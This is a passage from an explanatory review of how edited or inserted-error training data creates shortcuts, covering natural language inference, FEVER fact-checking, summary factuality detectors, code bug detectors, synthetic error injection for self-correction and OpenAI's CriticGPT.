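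Training on insertions produced the largest failures. The model improved on insertions and on deletions, which are the same edit in reverse, but fell 7 points below the baseline on word replacements and 14 points below it on negations. Training on phrase replacements transferred best, probably because that broad category includes changes similar to the other types of edit.

Two details in Joshi and He's appendix weaken the conclusion that training on one edit type damages performance on others. The negation test set has only 80 examples, so the 14-point drop is about 11 examples. Joshi and He also repeated the experiment with five different samples of training data. Models trained on insertions still did worse on average than models trained on ordinary data, scoring 57.8% against 66.8% on negations and 71.1% against 75.1% on word replacements. But models trained on word or phrase replacements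 now beat the baseline on all six types, so the evidence of damage rests mostly on insertions. An inserted detail often makes a hypothesis neutral, as when "the man" becomes "the tall man", and a model that sees mainly such edits may learn little about contradictions.

The damage also disappeared with a larger training set. When Joshi and He trained a model on 7,000 examples, 10% of which were insertions, its accuracy on word replacements was 80.4%, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on ordinary data. Both models had 77.3% accuracy on negations.

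Results were milder on BoolQ, the dataset of yes-or-no questions. Joshi and He put 683 edits of one type into a training set of 9,427 examples. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on phrase replacements from 69.0% to 80.8% and on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. Training on negations raised accuracy on negations from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered it by two or three points on word and phrase replacements, a loss not much larger than the variation between runs.

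Accuracy on unedited text also rose as the edits in the training data became more varied. Joshi and He found this on MultiNLI when they added edit types one at a time while keeping the inference training set at 1,400 examples.

### A stronger link between negation and contradiction

Kaushik and colleagues' edits weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut overall but strengthened one part of it. Joshi and He found that contradiction was already the most common label for hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" in the original data, and was even more common in the edited data. This is partly because "no" was among the words workers inserted most often when they revised a hypothesis to turn an entailment into a contradiction.

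One test for this shortcut adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every MultiNLI hypothesis, which in effect adds a negation without changing the label. In Joshi and He's experiment, accuracy on this test was 57.5% after training on ordinary data and 49.6% after training on edited data. They also tested unmodified, human-written MultiNLI examples whose hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise, and accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness on the test with the added phrase, where a model trained on the edited mixture did worse than one trained on only the mixture's 1,670 original examples.

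The association between shared words and entailment was also stronger in the edited data. Among pairs in which more than 90% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, an even larger share were entailments than in the original data. Joshi and He could not measure the harm, because models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the test designed to expose reliance on shared words.

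### Why question answering gave a different result

In *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021) looked for the harm Joshi and He had reported and did not find it. In their task, a system reads a question and a passage and picks out the answer. Their program started from a real question, retrieved a related passage containing a different answer, and had a language model write a question to match that answer. It then kept questions whose wording was close to the original. Some changed what the question referred to, turning "who is the captain of richmond football club?" into a question about the captain of the club's reserve team. Others changed what the question asked, for example to who wears number 9 for the club.

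They trained one model on each kind of change, using 52,000 altered questions and 90,000 ordinary ones, and measured how often a model that got the original question right also got the altered version right. With ordinary data alone, the figures were 64.7% for changed references and 52.9% for changed predicates (what the question asks). Training on either kind of change raised both figures, to 77.6% and 59.6% with changed references and to 73.3% and 63.1% with changed predicates.

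These gains may partly reflect familiarity with the program that generated the questions, since it produced both the training and the test examples. Training on changed references gave mixed results on three sets of human-written questions. The corresponding figure fell from 63.2% to 58.8% on a set of adversarial questions and from 44.9% to 40.5% on a contrast set. It rose from 51.7% to 56.9% on AmbigQA, where many of the paired questions differ in what they refer to, as the training questions did. Paranjape and colleagues conclude that training on a single kind of change does not degrade consistency, but the two falls are evidence against that.

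The amount of ordinary data is probably the most important difference between the studies. Paranjape and colleagues kept 90,000 ordinary questions in training, while Joshi and He's main inference experiment had 700 ordinary pairs, and the harm disappeared when they used several thousand. The share of edits alone seems unlikely to explain the contrast, because altered questions made up 37% of the question-answering data. The edits to the questions were also broader, closer to Joshi and He's phrase replacements than to their insertions. Inference also has only three labels, so a word like "not" can become associated with one of them across thousands of examples, whereas in this form of question answering the answer is a different phrase each time. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

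If ordinary data prevents the harm, the same remedy may not work for a dataset of genuine examples and edited negatives. Ordinary inference pairs include many kinds of contradiction, so they can teach a model what the edits leave out. Adding more genuine examples would not do this for a lie detector, because they contain no lies.

### Evidence from current language models

The experiments of 2018–2021 used fine-tuned models that are old and very small by today's standards. Today's language models can do the task from an instruction, without training on SNLI or MultiNLI, but clues in the hypothesis still help them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all nouns from the sentences and measured how much of a model's accuracy above chance remained. On MultiNLI, systems that answered without first reasoning kept 36–72%. On ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote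 to fool strong models, they kept 14–29%. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%), although this result comes from only 400 examples per task.

The models might have memorised MultiNLI, which is old and widely copied. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new examples with premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, either in the style of MultiNLI or under instructions to avoid its known clues, and volunteers checked the labels. When nouns were removed, all eight language models in the study kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style examples than on those written to avoid the clues. The advantage reversed when function words (small grammatical words, including "no" and "not") were removed instead. These results show that the clues help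 current models when words are missing, but they do not measure how heavily the models rely on the clues when they can read the whole sentence.

Nobody seems to have repeated Joshi and He's comparison of edit types with a current model. Recent studies of edited training data have mostly tested whether adding it helps, and the results vary with how the edits were made. In *Macro* (2026), adding edits from one language-model method improved topic classification on two datasets, while adding edits from another lowered accuracy on both. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that training on machine-made edits generally improved topic classification across languages when models were tested on edits made by people.

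Fallacy detection is the task closest to judging bad answers. For *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of sound and fallacious arguments on the same topics. Because GPT-4 wrote both halves of each pair, a text's source did not indicate its label. A detector trained only on labelled news comments wrongly flagged 64% of 150 valid arguments, taken mostly from Reddit. Adding the pairs to the training data, each repeated three times, cut this to 26.7% and barely changed performance on the original benchmark. Many of the valid arguments contained phrases such as "experts say" or "therefore", which the first detector had tended to treat as signs of a fallacy. None of the three detectors Singh compared was trained on a similar amount of extra ordinary data, so the study lacks the comparison that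 Huang and colleagues made.

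## Do fact-checking models use the evidence or the wording of altered claims?

Automated fact-checking is much like natural language inference, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and a passage of evidence in place of the premise. The system decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to do either. FEVER, a widely used fact-checking dataset, includes claims that people made by altering existing ones, which SNLI does not. Wording that gives away a claim's label in FEVER can therefore be an edit signature in the strict sense.

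### How annotators altered the claims in FEVER

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, presented 185,445 claims for checking against Wikipedia. Annotators received a random sentence from the introduction of a popular page and wrote claims based on it, each stating a single fact. They then altered these claims in six ways. The guidelines illustrate the edit types with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

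| Edit type | Altered claim | If the original is true |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom | Still true |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before | False |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France | Could be either |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner | Could be either |
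| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London | Could be either |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU | Still true |

Only negation reliably makes a true claim false. Rephrasing and generalising preserve the label, and the effect of the other three edits depends on the facts. A model could therefore infer a lot about the label from signs of negation, but little from general signs of editing.

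Thorne and colleagues noticed a related problem during trials, when most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not". The team gave the annotators more examples and changed the interface to highlight any alteration containing the word.

In a separate step, annotators who knew which page a claim came from, but not which sentence, looked for evidence in Wikipedia and marked the claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". So if an edit failed to make a claim false, the claim could still get the right label. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves, they found only four with the wrong label.

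### Verdicts without evidence

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims alone. It classified 61.7% of the development set correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three equally common labels. NSMN, the leading system at the time, was also given the evidence and scored 69.7%.

BERT's pretraining included Wikipedia, so it might have identified some false claims from facts learned there rather than from the claims' wording. To separate these explanations, Schuster and colleagues trained an older kind of classifier twice, once starting with word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) learned from a large body of text and once starting with random ones. The first version scored 57.3% and the second 54.1%.

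The second classifier's random embeddings contain no knowledge of the world, and it could hardly have learned the relevant facts from the training claims, because FEVER keeps all claims from any one source page in the same part of the dataset. Most of its 21-point advantage over guessing must therefore come from wording. BERT's higher score could come from processing the wording better, from memorised facts, or from both.

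The clues in a claim's wording are stronger when a model only has to separate supported claims from refuted ones. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, dropped the "not enough info" claims and trained RoBERTa on the rest. It scored 79.1% from the claim alone and 92.2% with the evidence, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the same study, RoBERTa scored 72.6% from the claim alone on a two-label version of Liar-Plus, a collection of real political statements that nobody had edited to make them false. Thorne and Vlachos attribute this to political viewpoints in the data. A high claim-only score therefore shows that the claim predicts the label, but researchers need to examine the text more closely to tell whether editing is the cause.

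### Finding the giveaway phrases

Schuster and colleagues looked for phrases that were both common and closely tied to a label. Ranking phrases by how often they occur with a label would favour rare ones, since a phrase that occurs once is always 100% associated with something. They used *local mutual information* instead, which for a phrase *w* and a label *l* is

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) × log[*p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*)].

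Here *p*(*l* | *w*) is the share of the phrase's occurrences in claims with that label, and *p*(*l*) is the label's overall share. The logarithm is zero if the phrase and the label are unrelated. The first factor, *p*(*w*, *l*), is the number of times the phrase occurs in claims with that label, divided by the total number of phrase occurrences in the data, so it gives common phrases more weight.

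The two-word phrase with the highest score for refuted claims was "did not", and 83% of its occurrences in the training data were in refuted claims. Refuted claims made up 20.5% of the training claims (29,775 of 145,449), which approximates *p*(*l*) well. The phrase thus made refutation about four times as likely, and the natural logarithm of this ratio, 0.83/0.205, is 1.40. Schuster and colleagues report an LMI of 0.001478. Dividing this by 1.40 gives a *p*(*w*, *l*) of about 0.00106, so roughly one in every 950 two-word phrases in the training data was a "did not" in a refuted claim.

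By comparison, a phrase that occurred only once, in a refuted claim, would have a slightly larger logarithm, 1.59, but if the data contained a million two-word phrases, its LMI would be only 0.0000016. The LMI of "yet to" was in between, at 0.000721. That phrase was more closely tied to refutation than "did not", at 90%, but less than half as common in refuted claims.

The association also held in the development set, where 90% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims. The rise from 83% is about what one would expect, since a third of the claims there are refuted instead of a fifth.

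Most of the other phrases near the top of the list were also negations, including "refused to", "failed to", "unable to" and "only ever". Schuster and colleagues attribute them to the way annotators altered true claims. Discouraging annotators from using "not" may have led them to some of these substitutes, which indicated the label at least as clearly. Phrases such as "at least" and "person who" were associated with supported claims, and may come from edits that made a claim more general. The team found that about 34% of the refuted claims in the development set contained at least one of the 1,000 phrases most associated with refutation.

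Claims can be altered without leaving such strong clues. In *FEVEROUS*, Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) monitored associations between words and verdicts while annotators wrote 87,026 new claims. For each Wikipedia passage or table, an annotator wrote two claims and then altered one, negating it 30% of the time and swapping a name or other entity another 30%. Altered claims were still refuted more often than the others, but BERT scored only 58% when given only the claim, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common label.

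The monitoring may not fully explain the result. FEVEROUS claims average 25 words instead of 9, so a single negation stands out less. Annotators also had to write equal numbers of supported and refuted claims for the first of the three, because they otherwise tended to write true ones.

### A test in which the claim is useless

A claim-only score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a system with access to the evidence relies on it. To test that, Schuster and colleagues built sets of four claim-evidence pairs. One set began with a refuted pair from FEVER:

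- Claim A: "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers."
- Evidence A: "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons."

An annotator then wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that contradicted the first two:

- Claim B: "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers."
- Evidence B: "He played for the Giants and no other team."

Evidence B is fictional, but the system's task is to judge each claim against the evidence it receives. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs:

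| | Evidence A (Lakers) | Evidence B (Giants) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim A (did not play for the Lakers) | Refuted | Supported |
| Claim B (played for the Lakers) | Supported | Refuted |

Each claim appears once with each label. A classifier given only the claim predicts the same label both times, so it is right exactly once. Its accuracy over the whole set is therefore 50%, whatever it has learned about the phrase "did not" or memorised about Magic Johnson. The same is true of a classifier given only the evidence.

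The full *symmetric test set* has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals. Two people labelled a sample of 285 and agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases.

NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on the newly written pairs. BERT's accuracy, this time with the evidence provided, fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Reweighting the training data to make the giveaway phrases less predictive of the labels raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs by only 3.3 percentage points.

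The systems may have used the evidence despite these low scores. A model that judges by the claim alone and gets the original pair right will get only one of the other three right. NSMN did better than that, so it probably made some use of the evidence. The team also chose only originals that NSMN had classified correctly, which affects the size of its fall. In such pairs, the claim's wording is more likely to favor the correct label, and that label becomes wrong when the evidence changes. A random sample of originals might have produced a smaller fall.

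Thorne and Vlachos later found higher accuracies on part of a larger collection of symmetric pairs: 74.8% for BERT and 78.3% for RoBERTa, before any attempt to correct the bias. BERT's score was more than 16 points above the earlier 58.3%, so the choice of test pairs and the details of training matter a great deal. Both models still did about ten points worse on the symmetric pairs than on FEVER.

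### Evidence that changes because Wikipedia changed

Writing enough symmetric pairs by hand to train a model would take a lot of work. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) found a large supply of contrasting evidence in Wikipedia's revision history. When an editor updates a fact, the old and new versions of the sentence are nearly identical but support different claims.

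Annotators for this dataset, VitaminC, examined 304,671 revised sentences and found a factual change in 107,056. Where possible, they wrote two claims for each change, one supported by the old version and refuted by the new, and the other the reverse. For example, when a revision raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, they wrote one claim that sales were below 5 million and another that sales were above it. Annotators tried not to copy exact figures and phrases, so that shared words would not reveal the answer.

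The real revisions produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Annotators produced another 163,180 by rewriting the evidence for FEVER claims, much as in the symmetric test set. In both parts, a change in the evidence reverses the verdict while the claim stays the same. A classifier that saw only the claim scored 50% on the part with real revisions, no better than always answering "supports".

The VitaminC team trained two sizes of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, with and without the new data. The adversarial claims in the table came from a competition to write claims that fool models trained on FEVER. The last column shows how often a model changed its verdict on a FEVER claim when the evidence changed:

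| Model and training data | FEVER | Real revisions | Adversarial claims | Symmetric pairs | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, FEVER | 95.1% | 54.8% | 62.0% | 81.2% | 55.5% |
| Smaller, FEVER and VitaminC | 94.2% | 86.3% | 68.8% | 91.6% | 85.9% |
| Larger, FEVER | 96.5% | 58.6% | 72.6% | 87.1% | 64.6% |
| Larger, FEVER and VitaminC | 96.1% | 88.9% | 80.9% | 94.8% | 90.9% |

In a separate experiment, the team kept the training set at 100,000 examples and varied the proportions of FEVER and VitaminC. Accuracy on the adversarial and symmetric sets rose with VitaminC's share, so more data alone does not explain the improvement. Huang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for edited inference data and got the opposite result.

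However, some of the larger gains partly reflect training on similar examples. The symmetric pairs and the test of changed verdicts both use evidence that annotators rewrote for FEVER claims, as does a third of VitaminC. The gain was 7 to 8 points on the adversarial claims, which are a more independent test. The team also trained on real and rewritten evidence together, so it is unclear how much the real revisions contributed.

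Real revisions have narrow coverage too, because people mostly update facts that change often. In a sample of 100 claims from each part of VitaminC, 48% of those based on real revisions were about quantities, compared with 9% of those based on rewritten evidence. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) similarly reports that about 47% of the real revisions changed a number. That makes VitaminC useful for testing whether models are sensitive to numbers, but a model trained only on the real revisions would have relatively few examples of changed names to learn from.

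Another experiment by Schuster and colleagues comes closer to comparing artificial edits with natural ones. It tested whether models could recognise when a Wikipedia revision had changed a fact. One model was trained on PAWS, a dataset made by swapping words in Wikipedia sentences and by machine-translating sentences into another language and back. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) was 93.4 on PAWS's own test set but 60.5 on real revisions. On the same revisions, just measuring how much of the sentence had changed scored 63.6, and a model trained on real revisions scored 83.2. Schuster and colleagues suspect that PAWS's scrambled names differ too much from the changes Wikipedia editors make. The mismatch in edits may not explain the whole drop, because the tasks also differ slightly: PAWS is about whether two sentences are paraphrases.

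### Memorised facts as a second shortcut

Current language models know so much that their accuracy from the claim alone no longer isolates the effect of wording. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims. The model was right 81.0% of the time from the claim alone and 87.3% with the correct evidence, a difference of four claims. Researchers can't remove such a model's knowledge by giving it random word embeddings.

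Claude did respond to the evidence, since its accuracy fell to 38.1% when it received passages found by a simple keyword search. Other models can respond less. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked language models for a verdict and the sentences that justified it, then deleted those sentences and asked again. A model that relied on the evidence should eventually answer "not enough info". On FEVER and other datasets, models often kept their original verdict through several rounds of deletion, sometimes citing an irrelevant sentence.

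Deng and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on memorised knowledge than on the evidence. An unchanged verdict can still be correct, because FEVER's annotators did not mark every relevant sentence, and a second valid justification may remain after the first is deleted. Their test also doesn't measure reliance on phrases like "did not". Neither shortcut works on the symmetric design, but a low score on it doesn't show which one a model used.

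### Small edits that leave little trace

*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports a case where a classifier mostly failed to find edits that predicted the label. A program altered *New York Times* articles by deleting "not" or "no" in some places and inserting the same number of negations elsewhere. For the insertions, it sampled 100 positions in the article and used GPT-2, an early language model, to find where a negation would read most naturally. The total number of negations did not change, so a classifier could not detect the edits by counting them. FEVER's annotators, by contrast, often added a negation to a nine-word claim without removing one elsewhere.

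The classifier was Grover, a language model trained on news and adapted to detect fake articles. Schuster and colleagues trained it further on original and altered articles, without outside evidence. Its accuracy was 53% with two edits per article, barely above chance, and 65% with six. Making ten edits did not improve accuracy further.

Grover could detect some small changes. When a language model had written a single sentence at the end of an otherwise human-written article, Grover detected it with 95% accuracy. The generated sentence had a recognisable style, whereas inserting a "not" to reverse a claim left almost no stylistic evidence for the classifier to detect.

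Every altered article in this dataset was labelled "fake" and every original "real", so the classifier could have raised its score either by recognising the edits or by judging the truth. At 53% accuracy, it had learned to do neither to a useful degree. The traces of editing were too faint, and the text of an article about unfamiliar events often gives no sign of which statements are true. In the earlier worked example, editing shifted the irrelevant feature *s* by 3 standard deviations. If *s* were the only clue, a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations would produce 53% accuracy, and a shift of about 0.8 would produce 65%. The rise in accuracy with six edits could come from awkward phrasing or from statements that contradict one another, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

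People did better with two edits per article, although they saw the negations highlighted. They recognised 91% of the original articles and 59% of the altered ones. The inserted negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of the altered articles they missed, so some of the "fake" articles may have been less false than their label implied.

In a second dataset from the same study, Grover's text generator answered questions about CNN articles and people labelled its answers as true or false, so the false examples were not made by editing true ones. The classifier reached 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Part of this accuracy came from an artifact in answer length. An answer counted as false if any part of it was false, so false answers tended to be longer, and predicting from length alone gave 56% accuracy. When the false answers were limited to ten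 words or fewer, the classifier's accuracy fell to 62%.

Two volunteers also judged about 100 of these answers. One had only the text, like the classifier, and got an F1 score of 68, slightly below the classifier's 71. The other could look things up and scored 84.

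## Do detectors trained on inserted errors catch the errors that models make?

The direct test is to train a detector on edited negatives and run it on natural ones. Some early tests used news summaries, because a reader can check a summary against its article.

### Corrupted news summaries

Kryściński and colleagues called their detector FactCC. It was a BERT classifier that read an article and one sentence and judged whether the article supported the sentence. They had studied the output of summarization systems of the time and found that most errors involved a wrong name, number or pronoun. Their editing program therefore made similar errors:

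| Edit | What the program did | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | Replaced a name with another from the article | "coach Guy Luzon" → "coach Bordeaux" | Incorrect |
| Number swap | Replaced a number or date with another from the article | "$12.6million" → "$3.45million" | Incorrect |
| Pronoun swap | Replaced a pronoun with another of the same grammatical kind | "his estranged wife" → "your estranged wife" | Incorrect |
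| Negation | Added or removed "not" after an auxiliary verb | "Snow was predicted" → "Snow wasn't predicted" | Incorrect |
| Paraphrase | Translated the sentence into another language and back | | Correct |
| Noise | Repeated or deleted random words | "Snow was predicted" → "Snow was was predicted" | Unchanged |

The program applied the first four edits to paraphrases as well as original sentences, so traces of machine translation appeared in both classes. But it always labelled a sentence with a swapped name or number as incorrect, so signs of a swap still predicted the label. The training set had about a million examples, half of them labelled incorrect.

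To test FactCC, Kryściński and colleagues labelled 503 sentences generated by ten summarization systems. FactCC's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect sentences, was 74%, compared with about 52% for the same kind of classifier trained on MultiNLI or FEVER and 50% for guessing. Training on inserted errors that resembled the target errors therefore worked much better than training on human-written examples from another task. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved summaries that violated common sense. People spot such errors easily, but the team could not see how to write an editing rule that produces them.

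Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, measured how much less accurate detectors are on natural errors than on inserted ones. They tested the FactCC recipe and a second one in which a language model wrote and ranked many paraphrases of a summary. The second recipe took the tenth-best paraphrase, which was more likely to contain an error, and labelled any new information in it as false.

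They used two collections of news articles. Summaries in CNN/Daily Mail stay close to the article's wording. In XSum, the first sentence of a BBC article serves as its summary, so systems trained on XSum learn to condense and rephrase heavily. The table shows the range of balanced accuracy across different detector designs:

| Training data | CNN/Daily Mail, inserted errors | CNN/Daily Mail, real summaries | XSum, inserted errors | XSum, real summaries |
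|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC recipe | 95–96% | 72–77% | 94–96% | 51–54% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 91–98% | 64–72% | 96–98% | 52–54% |
| 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by people | | 56% (best design) | | 66–79% |

On XSum, detectors that were nearly perfect on inserted errors did little better than guessing on errors made by models. Detectors trained on a far smaller set of human-labelled summaries did much better.

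Goyal and Durrett also sorted the errors by hand. On XSum, 60% of the errors made by BART, a leading system at the time, added information not in the article. FactCC's swaps only use names and numbers already in the article. On CNN/Daily Mail, most errors came from shortening or merging sentences. For example, one summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The FactCC recipe produced errors about who did what almost entirely by swapping pronouns.

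Bad labels probably also contributed to the failure on XSum. Both recipes used XSum's own summaries as correct examples, but Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that 75% of them contain errors or unsupported content. A detector trained on such data learns to accept added information, the most common error it later has to catch.

Training on natural errors had limits too. The detectors trained on human-labelled XSum summaries reached at most 56% on CNN/Daily Mail. Within XSum, however, they worked on summarization systems that were absent from their training data, and leaving out a system's summaries changed accuracy on that system by less than 3 points. Systems trained on the same collection apparently make similar errors, so matching a detector's training errors to the collection matters more than matching them to a particular system.

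These results are dated, because both the detectors, which had about 110 million parameters, and the summarization systems are far weaker than current models. One practical finding may still apply. As training went on, accuracy on inserted errors rose steadily while accuracy on real CNN/Daily Mail summaries swung up and down. A developer who had only inserted errors to test on could not have known which version of the detector to keep, and would also have reported an inflated score. The next section examines inflated scores in newer benchmarks.

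### The same type of bug, inserted and real

Detectors can fail on natural errors even when the inserted errors are of the same type. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, studied three types of programming mistake. For one type, using the wrong variable, they trained CuBERT, a BERT-like model for code, on correct functions and on copies with one such mistake inserted at random. The detector was almost perfect on new functions with inserted mistakes.

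When He and colleagues replaced the inserted mistakes in the test set with real ones from the revision histories of public software, the detector's recall (the share of bugs it found) fell by 56 percentage points. Its precision (the share of its warnings that were right) fell by only 7 points, but half of the test set was still buggy. When they added enough correct code to make bugs realistically rare, precision fell to 3%. Another detector's performance dropped similarly, even though a trained model had chosen which bugs to insert instead of picking them at random.

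### Injecting a model's own kind of error

Inserted bugs may still differ from real ones even when both fit a broad label like "wrong variable". In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such differences by copying errors that their models had actually made. They wanted to teach language models to notice and fix mistakes in their own step-by-step reasoning without the heavy computation of reinforcement learning. They used three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and gave them two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

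They designed the errors by training models on correct solutions and examining the mistakes the models still made. For multiplication, they chose six error types, including a missing or extra carry and a single wrong digit. For Sudoku, half the injected errors were illegal moves, and half filled a square that still had several candidates.

A program then inserted between one and four errors into 20% of the training solutions. In one solution, the correct step "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252" became three steps:

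1. The same sum with a wrong carry, giving 106252.
2. The words "Ah! I made a mistake".
3. The original, correct step.

Training rewarded the model for predicting the second and third steps but not the first, so it practised noticing the error but not making it.

Wu and colleagues checked how well the injected multiplication errors matched natural ones. They collected 100 solutions with errors and had the program generate 10,000 errors for the first wrong step in each. At least one generated error was identical to the model's own in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.

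For the main test, they cut off a solution just after its first error and let the trained model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next step admitted a mistake, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The errors were either injected or made naturally by a twin model, trained from the same base model but only on correct solutions.

On Sudoku, Qwen recognised 94% of injected errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma recognised 83% of injected errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen recognised 100% and 78% respectively, but its correction rate was 99% for injected errors and 40% for natural ones. The training raised final-answer accuracy by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and did not rise for Gemma.

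### What the experiment rules out

The multiplication results are strong evidence that a detector can fail even if its training data include the right kinds of error. Wrong labels cannot explain the failure, because a program can check arithmetic. Differences in wording cannot explain it either, because every step followed the same template. The failure also cannot be due only to checking being as hard as solving, because the largest drop was on Sudoku, where a move is easy to check.

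The evidence on missing error types is weaker for Sudoku. Wu and colleagues measured the match between inserted and natural errors only for multiplication, so Qwen's fall from 94% to 8% on Sudoku could partly reflect natural errors that their program rarely or never produced.

Even for multiplication, one match in 10,000 attempts is a lenient standard. An error that the program made once in 5,000 attempts would usually count as covered, although errors like it would rarely appear in the model's training. Wu and colleagues also report a stricter measure, whether the program gave the model's exact error a probability above 15%. It did so in 70% of Qwen's cases but only 30% of Gemma's. Qwen also recognised far more of its natural errors than Gemma did, so how often an error type appears in training may matter. But Qwen was a specialised mathematics model that already solved 92% of the multiplication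 problems, which could equally explain its advantage.

### Why natural errors are harder to notice

Models could still be relying on an edit signature, even though the wording was uniform. An inserted number usually has low probability under the model, so a model could learn to output an admission of error after any improbable step, without checking the arithmetic. That rule would work on injected errors but fail on natural ones, which occur because a nearly identical model gave them the highest probability. A simple test of this explanation would be whether models detected improbable errors more often than probable ones, but Wu and colleagues don't report this.

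Wu and colleagues suggest that natural errors depend on context. A model makes mistakes on steps that are hard for it, whereas the program chose steps at random. Many injected errors were therefore in steps that the model could do correctly, where redoing the sum would expose the mistake. The matching test could not detect this difference because it began at steps where the model had already gone wrong, so it didn't measure whether the program would have chosen those steps. However, Wu and colleagues also tried more complex ways of choosing steps and found no improvement, which counts against their explanation, though they don't describe what they tried.

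A model may also be unable to reject an answer to which it still assigns a high probability. If it redoes a hard calculation, it may get the same wrong result. Qwen repeated the original error in a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural multiplication error. Wu and colleagues write that when models recognised an error but failed to correct it, they almost always repeated the original error. Their figures for Qwen on multiplication imply that this happened in at most about 40% of such cases, which is still often enough to suggest that recognising an error and finding the right answer are separate abilities.

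Another experiment separates this difficulty from a general reluctance of models to correct themselves. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer and let the model continue. Across 14 open models, final accuracy averaged 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models could correct these errors but did not. Tsui attributes this to training data that contain few corrections. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that earlier work does not formally explain why producing a word makes a model less able to detect an error in it.

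This reluctance cannot explain the results of Wu and colleagues, because they put both injected and natural errors in the model's own reasoning. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as the user's. Even then, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Tsui notes that the models may lack the knowledge to recognise these errors.

The three explanations overlap because random insertion tends to produce improbable errors on easy steps. Researchers could separate the explanations by inserting probable errors on easy steps and improbable errors on hard ones.

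### Critics trained on inserted bugs

A year and a half earlier, OpenAI had obtained better results with inserted errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review Python code written by ChatGPT. Given a question and an answer, it commented on specific passages.

Most of the training data came from what the team called tampering, in which a contractor inserted a subtle bug into an answer by ChatGPT and described it as if they had found it in a code review. Contractors ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. The team did not enforce this rule strictly but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The team trained a reward model to predict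 these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on the reward model.

The team tested CriticGPT on new inserted bugs and on natural ones, which were ChatGPT mistakes that an earlier contractor had noticed. On the natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human reviewers' critiques in 63% of comparisons, and to ordinary ChatGPT's critiques also in 63%. The advantage over human reviewers was larger on inserted bugs, where contractors preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time.

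People may prefer a critique for reasons other than the number of bugs it catches. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes the preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's partly to fewer trivial complaints and fewer invented problems. After reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs. It became more thorough than ChatGPT after the team added a search procedure that generated many critiques and favoured longer ones.

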